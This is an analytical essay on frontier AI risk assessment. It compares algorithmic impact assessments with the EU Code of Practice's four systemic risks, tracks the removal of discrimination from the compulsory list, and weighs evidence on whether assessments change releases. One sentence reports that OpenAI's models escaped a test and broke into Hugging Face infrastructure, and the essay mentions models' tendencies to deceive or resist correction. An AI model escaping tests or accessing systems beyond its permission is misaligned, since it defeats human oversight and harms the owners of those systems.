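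The meaning of "systemic risk" changed as the term moved from finance to platform law and then to the AI Act. In finance, the risk spreads between institutions, and on a platform it spreads among users. Under the AI Act, it spreads down the value chain, from a model to the products built on it. The Act also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, a condition found in neither the financial definition nor the platform law. Hacker and colleagues call this requirement a conceptual error, because a widely used older model could also do systemic damage. The requirement suggests that lawmakers took the label from finance and the concern with capabilities from frontier AI companies and researchers.

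Practice has also diverged. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the first report on platform risks by the EU's board of national regulators narrowed the law's purpose by covering only risks that had already materialised, when the law also covers foreseeable ones. Frontier assessment deals largely with events that have never happened, so such a report could offer little guidance on how to estimate them. Frontier assessment seems to have inherited vocabulary and legal form from the platform law more than a method.

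### ISO 31000 and the common stock

A simpler explanation for many of the similarities is that both kinds of assessment draw on general risk management. ISO 31000, guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, is meant for any organisation and any kind of risk. Under these guidelines, an organisation first decides what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, compares the results with its criteria, and deals with the risks that exceed them. Throughout, it consults the people concerned, keeps records and reviews its work.

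The Code follows nearly the same order, and Canada's procedure also has steps for identifying and reducing risk. Two groups working independently could have produced these similarities by following ordinary management practice.

Some documents support this account. The companies' White House commitments mention the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, as an example of the standards they might share, and NIST adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000. Anthropic said that its 2024 policy revision drew on risk management in "other high-consequence industries". The AI Act has a related origin in rules on goods such as machinery and toys, and Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls it "a product safety legislation at heart".

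Frontier developers do not seem to have started from ISO 31000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which is organized by the steps of that standard, finds that emerging safety practices often diverge from established frameworks, or may even undermine them. If companies had built their procedures from the standard, there would be fewer such conflicts. The paper also describes recent proposals to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, which suggests that many of the shared methods arrived after the first safety frameworks, as people tried to make those frameworks more rigorous.

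AI Now openly modeled algorithmic impact assessment on environmental assessment, but neither Anthropic's first policy nor the 2023 evaluation paper mentions environmental assessment. The frontier procedures also lack its most distinctive parts, the comparison with alternatives and the period for public comment. General risk management requires neither as a formal step. If frontier assessment had descended from environmental assessment, some trace of them would probably remain.

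### How well each account holds up

No record shows that the designers of frontier assessment borrowed the procedure of algorithmic impact assessment. Anthropic's first policy, the 2023 evaluation paper and the AI Act's recitals on systemic risk do not mention AI Now's proposal or Canada's questionnaire. Developers did take the model card, tests for bias and ideas about auditing from the surrounding research. The EU's version also acquired some fundamental-rights language through the Digital Services Act, but nobody has shown that this language came from algorithmic impact assessments.

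A shared source in risk management explains the similar sequence of steps better than direct borrowing does, and the references to NIST and other industries give this explanation some support. It is a weak explanation for the first safety frameworks, which appeared before most of the work to align them with risk management standards. By 2026 the two literatures had begun to merge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, cites ISO 31000, a review of AI impact assessments and a work on fundamental rights impact assessments, along with papers on risk thresholds for frontier models.

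The evidence is strongest for a separate line of descent, at least for Anthropic, which named biosafety levels and ARC Evals as its sources. The evaluation paper adds hazard analysis and tests for dangerous capabilities to these sources. They do not explain the EU's term "systemic risk" or the legal duties attached to it, which owe more to finance and platform regulation.

The evidence therefore does not show that frontier risk assessment descended from algorithmic impact assessment. The older practice has only a few connections to the newer one, through people and shared reading. Records from the Code's working groups or from the final negotiations over the AI Act could still reveal a closer link, since people can bring an idea to a meeting without citing its source.

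## How did the harms under assessment change?

The first algorithmic impact assessments focused mostly on unfair decisions, such as a wrongly refused benefit or a biased risk score. The EU's Code of Practice instead requires every signatory to assess four dangers to society: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. The Code's first two drafts also required signatories to assess discrimination, but the drafters removed that requirement in March 2025.

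### Allocation, representation and due process

In a 2017 lecture Kate Crawford, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and co-wrote its 2018 proposal, divided the harms of biased systems into two kinds. An allocative harm denies a group resources or opportunities, as when a bank's software turns down more creditworthy women than creditworthy men. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts or labels a group in a way that reinforces the group's subordination. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had found an example in 2013. Online searches for names given mostly to Black babies were more likely to bring up advertisements hinting at an arrest record. An employer who saw such an advertisement while looking up an applicant might have thought less of them, even though the advertisement itself did not deny anyone a job.

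Allocative harms are easier to assess than representational harms because each one happens at a definite time and assessors can count the refusals. Representational harms build up over many small encounters that no official decided on. The AI Now and Canadian procedures suited allocative harms better because they applied to systems that make or support decisions.

The early assessments were also meant to protect due process, a person's chance to learn why an official decided against them and to contest the decision. A system can deny people this chance even when its scores are accurate. The Houston teachers who sued over their performance scores could not check them because the vendor kept its method secret. In 2017 a federal court let their due process claim go ahead, and the school district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

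Canada's directive groups possible harms under people's rights, their health or well-being, their economic interests, and the survival of ecosystems. A program that helps issue fishing licences could treat every applicant fairly and still damage a fish stock. The directive also weighs harms by how long they last and how reversible they are. Effects are typically brief and reversible at Level I, short-term and probably reversible at Level II, continuing and hard to reverse at Level III, and permanent at Level IV. Officials can misjudge reversibility if they consider only their own part in a decision. If an office wrongly stops a housing benefit and the family is evicted, paying the arrears six months later won't get them their flat back.

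### The Code's four risks

The Code's definitions, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, concern much larger events. A model poses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk if, for example, it makes weapons of these kinds much easier to obtain or much more destructive. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical systems such as power grids. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

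Of the four, manipulation is the closest to the older concerns. Its definition mentions fundamental rights and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. Using a model to send thousands of voters from one ethnic minority a false polling date would fit the Code's definition and also be discriminatory. A landlord who refused to rent to one family because of its ethnicity, and used the same model to write the refusal, would also be discriminating, but on far too small a scale for the Code to cover.

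The victims have changed along with the list of harms. A Canadian department knows who applies to its programme, and each applicant receives a decision from an identifiable office. Nobody can list in advance the people an epidemic or a hospital cyberattack would harm. These victims also have no decision to appeal, so the loss of due process has no real counterpart among the Code's four risks.

Both procedures consider whether harm can be reversed, but on different scales. Canadian officials ask whether a person could recover from a decision. The Code treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if the damage would take society extraordinary effort to repair, could spread faster than anyone could respond, or could set off further disasters. It also considers whether a few people could harm a great many, a criterion that fits bioterrorism much better than decisions about benefits.

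Assessments also shifted from harms that people had already observed, such as errors in COMPAS scores, to harms that might happen. The digital rights organisation CDT (2024) complained that the Code's first draft neglected evidence-backed risks to rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, which commented on the March 2025 draft, described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Humans did not permanently lose control of those models, but the incident makes the comparison to science fiction hard to defend.

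CDT's complaint better supports assessing both kinds of harm than excluding unprecedented ones. A company that waited for AI-assisted epidemics to happen before assessing the risk would be too late. Still, a developer has less excuse for ignoring evidence it already has of bias in its models than for misjudging a danger nobody has seen.

Assessors used to look at the setting in which an office used a system, and now look mainly at what a model can do. The Code distinguishes a model's capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, from its propensities, or what it tends to do, and classes discriminatory bias as a propensity. Few people would call bias an ability, so it fits awkwardly into a law about "high-impact capabilities". But loss of control stayed on the list, even though propensities such as a tendency to deceive or to resist correction are central to it.

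### Discrimination in the Code's drafts

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which came out on 14 November 2024. It listed six risks for signatories to treat as systemic, including "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". The drafters had not settled what made a risk systemic and asked readers for suggestions. They also asked how the Code should deal with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and sexual images of adults made without their consent.

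The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, cut the list to five by moving automated AI research into the category of lost human oversight. It kept discrimination and described it in terms similar to AI Now's. One example was the widespread use of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems", which could discriminate illegally against large numbers of people. Another was a model that passed its discriminatory patterns on to many products built from it. The category did not cover deliberate misuse of a model to discriminate.

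In March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the list to four risks and moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". The final Code of July 2025 kept the same four. The table lists the name of each risk in each version.

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
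| Weapons | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" |
| Cyberattacks | "Cyber offence" | "Cyber offence" | "Cyber offence" | "Cyber offence" |
| Control | "Loss of Control" | "Loss of human oversight" | "Loss of control" | "Loss of control" |
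| AI research by AI | "Automated use of models for AI Research and Development" | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | "Persuasion and manipulation" | "Large-scale, harmful manipulation" | "Harmful manipulation" | "Harmful manipulation" |
| Discrimination | "Large-scale discrimination" | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Not compulsory; "risk to non-discrimination" is in an appendix | Not compulsory; "non-discrimination" is an example to draw upon |

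Privacy was never on the compulsory list. The November draft listed large-scale privacy infringements as something signatories "may" consider. The December draft would have committed them to considering such infringements, along with sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. The March draft weakened that commitment too, but it downgraded discrimination the most.

### Why the drafters took it off the list

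The drafters said in March that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They accepted that some of the dropped risks were serious, but found them "better addressed" by other rules, including the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act.

Their first reason closely follows the Act's definition of systemic risk. Employers, courts and banks discriminated with much simpler software long before anyone built a frontier model.

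However, the same definition had applied in December. The second draft listed the considerations behind its choice of risks. The first was whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, and another was whether the model's provider could meaningfully assess it. The drafters included discrimination with those considerations in mind, so their reading of the law, or the weight they gave to each consideration, must have changed over the winter.

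The other reason is that the maker of a general-purpose model lacks the information to judge whether unequal treatment is illegal. That depends on what a decision is for, which law applies and whether the organisation could have reached its aim in a fairer way. A pension fund, for example, may treat people differently by age in ways that an employer may not. The company that turns the model into a recruitment product, or the employer who uses it, knows much more about these circumstances.

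Critics suspected that the drafters also wanted to make the Code easier to sign. A joint letter from civil society groups and academics, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), quotes the drafters as wanting "to make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. If so, the risks those companies had already chosen to address helped shape which risks the law covers. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris report in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025) that someone at a workshop on the draft spoke of reducing the demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules prevented them from naming the speaker, so this is weak evidence of what the drafters intended.

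### The negotiators' objection

In late March eight of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, including Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states, and Brando Benifei, protested to Commissioner Virkkunen. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks providers must assess. High-impact capabilities help to determine whether a model is covered, but in their view the provider of a covered model must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform's size brings it within the rules but does not limit the harms it must consider.

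They also pointed to recital 110, which mentions how models can give rise to harmful bias and discrimination. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors made the same point and noted that the G7 code behind the recital also asks developers to attend to bias and privacy. One of the co-authors, Laura Caroli, had worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser.

The recital is good evidence that lawmakers had discrimination in mind. But the negotiators' distinction between covered models and assessed risks is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which requires the *risk* to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A recital cannot override a condition set by an article, and courts give little weight to negotiators' later accounts of what they meant. The negotiators argued more convincingly that such an important choice belonged to legislators, who had put rights into the definition, and not to the drafters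 of a voluntary code.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) offered an argument for including some discrimination under the drafters' own definition of systemic risk. It cited research suggesting that larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English, even as they get better at understanding it. The researchers gave models the same content in two dialects and asked what they would expect of each writer, such as the person's job. A model could avoid openly racist statements and still assign worse jobs to speakers of African American English. If some biases grow with a model's abilities, discrimination may sometimes be specific to advanced models. This supports testing for it, though it would not bring every kind of bias within the definition.

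### Do other laws fill the gap?

CDT also answered the drafters' claim that other laws were better suited to the problem. Many products built on a frontier model are not high-risk systems, so the Act's main protections for rights do not apply to them. Article 27 applies only to some deployers. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to rights, but only those they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information they supply. CDT argued that if bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the product is unlikely to remove it. This argument goes slightly too far, since a vendor can sometimes compensate for a model's weakness or choose a different model, though it would first have to know about the weakness.

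Under the March draft, model providers had to document how they looked for identifiable biases in their training data, but they did not have to pass that information to the companies building on the model, so those companies might not have known about the biases. The Act's rule that providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias does not help much because, as CDT pointed out, it affects a model's training data only when the same company provides both the model and the system.

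The laws outside the Act also leave gaps. European data protection authorities decided that whether the GDPR covers a model depends on the case. The Digital Services Act requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess their effects on rights. The Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest technology companies, contains no such duty.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues added that model providers are often the only ones who can act, because they alone can inspect and clean the training data. Researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a well-known public dataset, but only because its makers had let outsiders search it, and most developers keep their data private.

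Once discrimination was off the compulsory list, signatories no longer had to define risk tiers for it, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable. Outside evaluators would examine only the risks the provider had selected, as the 5Rights letter warned, so nobody had to check whether the provider was right to leave discrimination out. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the four working groups, also objected that the draft had made assessing rights optional.

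Assessing discrimination was "optional" under the March draft more in effect than in wording. A signatory still had to select any other systemic risk it could reasonably foresee, if that risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the signatory itself judged whether discrimination met that condition, and it had less work to do if it decided that discrimination did not.

The critics have the better argument about who is best placed to assess discrimination. The drafters were right that a developer can't determine whether a particular refusal is illegal, but it can test whether its model treats otherwise identical people differently, and it can do so once for everyone who later builds on the model. The December draft had allowed for this by accepting that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it.

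### What the final Code requires

The final text partly returned to the earlier approach. Signatories must first list the risks that could come from their model and might be systemic. They must consider five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, and they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination and privacy. In the March draft, these two were matters for "potential consideration". Some of the other examples, such as public mental health and the concentration of power, were not named in the March draft.

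The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which ones meet the Act's three conditions for a systemic risk. If discrimination fails any condition, the signatory can drop it. But every signatory must assess the four specified risks, whatever it finds.

Discrimination could sometimes pass the filter. An advanced model might be able to infer from an applicant's writing that the person was ill or belonged to a religious minority, something weaker models could not do. Employers using the model might then reject people on these grounds without asking about them. The developer would have to analyse this risk fully and decide whether it was acceptable.

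The drafters made two other additions after March. The Code now lists capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among its sources of risk, and it gives disregard for those rights as an example of a model's misalignment with human values. The AI Office can cite these additions if a company leaves rights out of its analysis. But although the drafters had softened the text, they kept the interpretation behind it. Their statement on the final Code asked the Commission to make clear that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

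CDT noted that the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report a case of large-scale discrimination even though the Code had allowed it to leave that risk out of its full assessment.

### How far developers test for bias

Developers do test for some social effects without being told to. One common test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, gives a model short stories that leave out the fact needed to answer a question. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. A model that names the grandfather has relied on a stereotype about age. The test checks for a real fault, but a model could answer every such question correctly and still misjudge claimants whose letters are badly spelled.

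Two studies from 2025 suggest that this work has been receiving less attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, started from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, of which 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. It compared the output of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on pre-deployment work such as alignment and testing, while their attention to problems in use, including bias, declined. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what a company does, since it may test a product thoroughly and publish nothing.

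*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Anka Reuel and colleagues, looked more directly at testing. Reuel had been a vice-chair of the Code's working group on governance. The study covered 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 post-release evaluations, on subjects including bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had worsened over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders tested for bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

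Outsiders can't do all of this work, because only the developer knows where its data came from or what its training runs consumed. In interviews for the same study, developers indicated they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. The contents of the Code's compulsory list therefore matter more than they would if companies reported on these subjects anyway.

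The companies' safety frameworks do little to make up for this. The 5Rights letter lists nine that the drafters had cited, from developers including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and finds that only one set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in a meaningful way. Some developers report bias results outside their frameworks. But the framework is where a company states which results would make it hold back a model, and poor results on bias tests are seldom among them.

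### One model in a benefits office

A hypothetical city benefits office uses an assistant built on a frontier model. The assistant reads housing benefit claims and recommends which ones to refuse, and staff accept almost every recommendation. The model is slightly worse at understanding letters from people writing in a second language, and more often marks their accounts as inconsistent. Of the office's 10,000 eligible claimants each year, 1,000 write in a second language. The office wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them and 4 per cent of everyone else, so ten more of these claimants lose their benefit each year than would at the lower rate. The same model is good enough at hacking to help criminals break into a hospital's computer systems.

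Under AI Now's procedure, the office would have had to disclose the assistant before committing to it. Advice groups for migrants could have raised the language problem during the consultation. Researchers could have written pairs of claims with identical facts, one in fluent prose and one with a learner's mistakes, and compared the recommendations. With thousands of pairs, they could have detected a difference of one percentage point. They would have had no reason to test the model's hacking skill. The procedure might also have failed at the first step if the assistant had arrived as a new feature of the city's office software and nobody had thought of it as an automated decision system.

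Canada's questionnaire would apply because the assistant recommends decisions, even though officials make them. The officials would have to rate the effect on claimants' economic interests and how reversible it is. They would probably answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data was biased, since the model's developer has not shown it to them. That answer would be public. If the system reached Level II, an expert reviewer might then insist on a comparison by language. Nothing in the questionnaire would reveal the danger to hospitals.

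Once Article 27 applies, in December 2027, the office would have to name the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. A conscientious official would think of people writing in a second language. But the official would depend on the vendor's figures, which might not be broken down by language. The official could also complete the form without testing anything. To describe human oversight, the official would explain how staff review each recommendation, but might not mention, or know, how rarely staff disagree with the recommendations.

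Under the Code, the model's developer would examine the hacking, test it at length and add safeguards before release. It would also have to put discrimination on its initial list of risks. But it could reasonably conclude that this risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities, because a weaker model would misread the same letters, and end the analysis there. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would not catch the problem either, because none has a threshold for discrimination.

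Even a careful office could miss the pattern in its own records. If it rechecked every refusal, it would find about 50 wrongful ones among the 1,000 claimants writing in a second language, compared with the 40 expected at everyone else's rate. That difference could easily be due to chance. If 300 similar offices bought the assistant, about 3,000 extra people a year would lose their benefit, and combining the offices' figures would make the pattern unmistakable. None of these procedures requires anyone to combine the figures. The developer could find the fault before release with the same paired letters that the researchers would have used, but the Code lets it leave the problem to offices that each have too few cases to detect it.

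## Do these assessments change what is built or deployed?

There is no well-documented case of a Canadian department abandoning an automated system because of its algorithmic impact assessment. AI companies have added safeguards or limited a release after testing a model, and in a few cases the test results clearly contributed to the decision. More often, press coverage, commercial interests or the law could explain a change just as well as the assessment that came before it.

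### How many assessments Canada has published

Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted only five published assessments from Canadian departments in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, the staff review that preceded the 2023 amendments. They pointed out that the directive exempted systems from before April 2020 and that the pandemic had then taken up much of departments' time. Some departments may not have known about the directive. By August 2024 the number had reached 22, according to Kaye (2024) in *AI Governance on the Ground*. Nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department.

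An independent register lists many more automated tools than there are published assessments. Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, spent two years compiling the Tracking Automated Government register from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. In April 2024 it listed 303 tools, 95 per cent of them used by federal agencies, according to the CTV News article *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. That is about 288 federal tools, or 16 for each of the 18 assessments published by then.

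This ratio does not measure how many departments broke the rules. The government replied that many of its uses of AI have no direct effect on people or businesses. Software that tracks invasive plants or spots marine mammals in aerial photographs, for example, needs no assessment. Redden's sources also often did not show when an agency had started using a tool or whether it had stopped, so her list may include abandoned pilots and systems old enough to be exempt.

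Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the government's own register, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), until someone decides which of its systems support an administrative decision. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the register and found that departments used 86 per cent of them internally. That leaves about 57, but some internal tools need an assessment too. A program that sorts visa applications, for example, affects the applicants even if only immigration officers use it. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa suggested making these systems easier to identify by linking each register entry to its assessment. Departments are meant to publish the assessments on the open government portal, and Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register*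 that some are there.

Departments faced little risk of a penalty for skipping the assessment. Bitar and colleagues reported that, at the time of their review, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive. The published assessments also varied in quality. Deshaies told Kaye that they had improved over five years, and that departments had often left the early ones to computing staff, who might know little about law or human rights.

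### Has an assessment changed a system?

Published Canadian assessments are poor evidence of whether the process changes a system, because departments have to publish only the answers they give just before launch, not those from the start of design. If the first assessment led officials to drop a source of data, readers would see only the improved design. They would see nothing if the department had abandoned the project. Publishing both sets of answers would at least show what changed in the systems that launched.

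Departments have dropped AI projects for other reasons. The Public Health Agency of Canada stopped searching social media for warning signs of suicide partly because of the cost and the methods. In March 2021, National Defence ended a programme that used AI in hiring, a month after the Globe and Mail reported that the privacy commissioner believed the department had skirted federal rules. The timing suggests that the criticism may have influenced the decision, but does not prove it.

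Canada's assessments have been more useful to lawyers. They are the main public source that Will Tao, who represents immigrants and refugees in British Columbia, has about the systems that handle his clients' applications. The immigration department published one with an analysis of how a work-permit tool affected different groups. It helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influenced how the tool sorted applicants. Tao had requested such analyses before, with little success. The information may help a lawyer contest a decision even if the department never changes the tool.

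A system did change during an assessment in San José, California. In July 2023 the city council asked staff to find out whether object-recognition software could help enforce parking rules. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle, and companies used the images to train software to detect potholes, blocked bicycle lanes and illegal dumping, along with tents and vehicles people might be living in. The city's privacy office was already working with Data & Society, a research institute in New York, on an assessment that would let community groups respond. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing, as they thought it should.

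While the researchers were still working on the assessment, the Guardian revealed the pilot on its front page. After a public outcry, the city shifted its focus from tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025), who worked on the assessment, credit the article with getting the city to act. Their account is believable because they had good reason to credit the assessment instead. The assessment may still have influenced the choice of road safety, which residents had named as a priority during it.

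Young and Kneese advise future assessors to report directly to senior officials, publish early findings and consider working with journalists. They acknowledge that working with journalists has a drawback, because assessors usually need the organisation's cooperation to see the system.

Nobody can know what San José would have done without the article, but a study of facial recognition had a comparison group. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, and most of all with darker-skinned women. A year later Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that the systems of companies named in that audit were significantly less biased than those of companies it had not covered. The researchers had not chosen the companies at random, so other differences between them could account for part of the gap. This is still better evidence of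 cause than a single before-and-after story, but it is evidence for public audits by outsiders, not for organisations' assessments of themselves.

Dutch public bodies tested their fundamental rights assessment on 15 algorithms between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Report publication*. The pilot report from the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommends closer coordination, especially between municipalities that use the same algorithm. This could help expose faults like the one in the housing benefit example, which shows up only when many offices combine their figures.

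Governments have had similar trouble with other kinds of impact assessment. *Impact assessment in governments*, a Scottish Government literature review, finds that officials often do the minimum and start late. For example, the OECD found in 2020 that Dutch officials tended to complete assessments of new regulations late in the process, when there was little room to consider alternatives.

### When the measure misses the harm

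An assessor can follow every step and still measure the wrong thing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that an "impact" does not exist until somebody decides what to count, and that organisations tend to count what they can easily measure.

Metcalf and colleagues' first example is a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar. The consultants identified impacts on rights such as security and privacy, noting for example that Facebook might fail to remove accounts that incited violence. They did not mention the flight of about 650,000 Rohingya to Bangladesh, a refugee crisis that critics accused Facebook of contributing to. Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including its commander-in-chief's. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to both the assessment and public pressure,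 so it is unclear from this case what the assessment would have achieved alone.

The second example is a risk score for child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The software predicted whether someone would refer a child to the authorities again or officials would take the child into foster care, not whether the child would be abused. A family whose neighbours often report it could score highly even if nobody had hurt a child, while abuse that nobody reported would not count. An assessor who checked only how accurately the software predicted referrals would miss both problems.

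Adding more measures does not fully solve this, because of what Metcalf and colleagues call the "assessor's regress". Checking whether an assessment has covered all the harms requires a list of the harms, and getting that list requires an assessment. They think people can only end the regress by agreeing that the list is good enough. Engineers, social scientists and the people affected would all have to take part, the affected people would be paid for their work, and the results would go to a body with the power to demand changes. This remedy is sensible where people disagree about facts, but less convincing where their interests conflict, as they might when a city wants to clear vehicles from its streets and people are living in those vehicles.

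Frontier developers face the same difficulty when they use exam scores to judge whether a model could help cause an epidemic. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models, so they have no measure for some harms.

### When paperwork replaces the purpose

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst expects problems even with good measures, because the companies being assessed have most of the knowledge and therefore considerable discretion. He writes about private firms, so his argument fits AI developers better than Canadian government departments. The two goals he gives assessment are to make developers consider harms early enough to prevent them and to create records from which regulators and other developers can learn.

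He thinks that "liability avoidance and the profit motive" will make the first goal hard to achieve. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into how American employers responded to discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they set up offices, training courses and procedures. Managers talked more about diversity, which they could present as good for business, than about discrimination. In time even judges began to treat the procedures as evidence of compliance, whether or not the workplace had become fairer, and this could happen without anyone in the company acting in bad faith.

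Selbst's main remedy is for legislators to set minimum standards for results and to specify which harms count, because companies can reinterpret a vague duty much more easily than a precise one. He admits that precise standards may lead companies to treat the regulator as an opponent and do no more than the standard demands. He also wants affected communities to have a say and eventually some control.

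Selbst partly disagrees with Metcalf and colleagues about how to specify the harms. Metcalf and colleagues think a regulator knows too little about people's lives to draw up the list by decree. The EU's Code of Practice gives each side some support. Its four compulsory risks prevent a company from ignoring biological weapons, as Selbst would want. But its drafters removed discrimination from the same list, and companies can now drop that risk early in their analysis. A law could avoid the worst of both problems by setting a minimum list and giving affected people a way to add to it.

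Selbst is more hopeful that people can learn from the assessments. Not every company has to comply for this to happen, because once there are enough good reports on similar systems, another adds little. Well-known companies may also go further than the law requires, and others may then copy them. Canada's experience offers some evidence that this learning happens. Bitar and colleagues reviewed the directive and found that departments had to test their data for bias but not their models, and did not have to publish expert reviews. They recommended changing both rules, and the government later required departments to publish at least a summary of each review. But such learning depends on who can read the records, and most developers and researchers see only the parts of a Model Report that a company publishes.

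### How outsiders rate the developers

Independent raters have given the developers low marks. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. In the December 2025 edition, experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities.

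The index covers a company's conduct as a whole. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked only at the frameworks, scoring twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would accept, say which abilities would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

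Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 52 per cent just by adopting the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks. Companies with low scores could therefore have improved a good deal without inventing new practices, even if the criteria were too demanding for a young industry. The score doesn't measure whether a company follows its framework, and a company with a modest framework might follow it carefully.

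The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker at evaluating AI systems and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The contributors included developers such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. The report warns against reading its results as a ranking. The results measure how ready governments are, so a country could score well without ever having altered a model's release.

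### Releases that changed after an assessment

The strongest evidence that an assessment changed a release is Anthropic's launch of two models under different protections on 22 May 2025. In one of its tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. From this and other tests, Anthropic concluded that it could rule out dangerous ability in Sonnet 4 but not in Opus 4. It then applied ASL-3, its third level of protection, for the first time, giving only Opus 4 the extra filters and security.

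Anthropic released both models on the same day, under the same competitive pressure, so the test results are the most likely reason for the difference. But Opus 4 was also the more capable model in general, and Anthropic might have protected it more heavily anyway. The test groups were small, and a good written plan is only a proxy for a real attempt to acquire a weapon. The assessment changed the safeguards but did not stop the release. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard eight days earlier, so it had set the strength of the protections itself, and the assessment determined only which model got them.

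OpenAI made a similar choice that July with ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it treated the model as having reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology and added safeguards.

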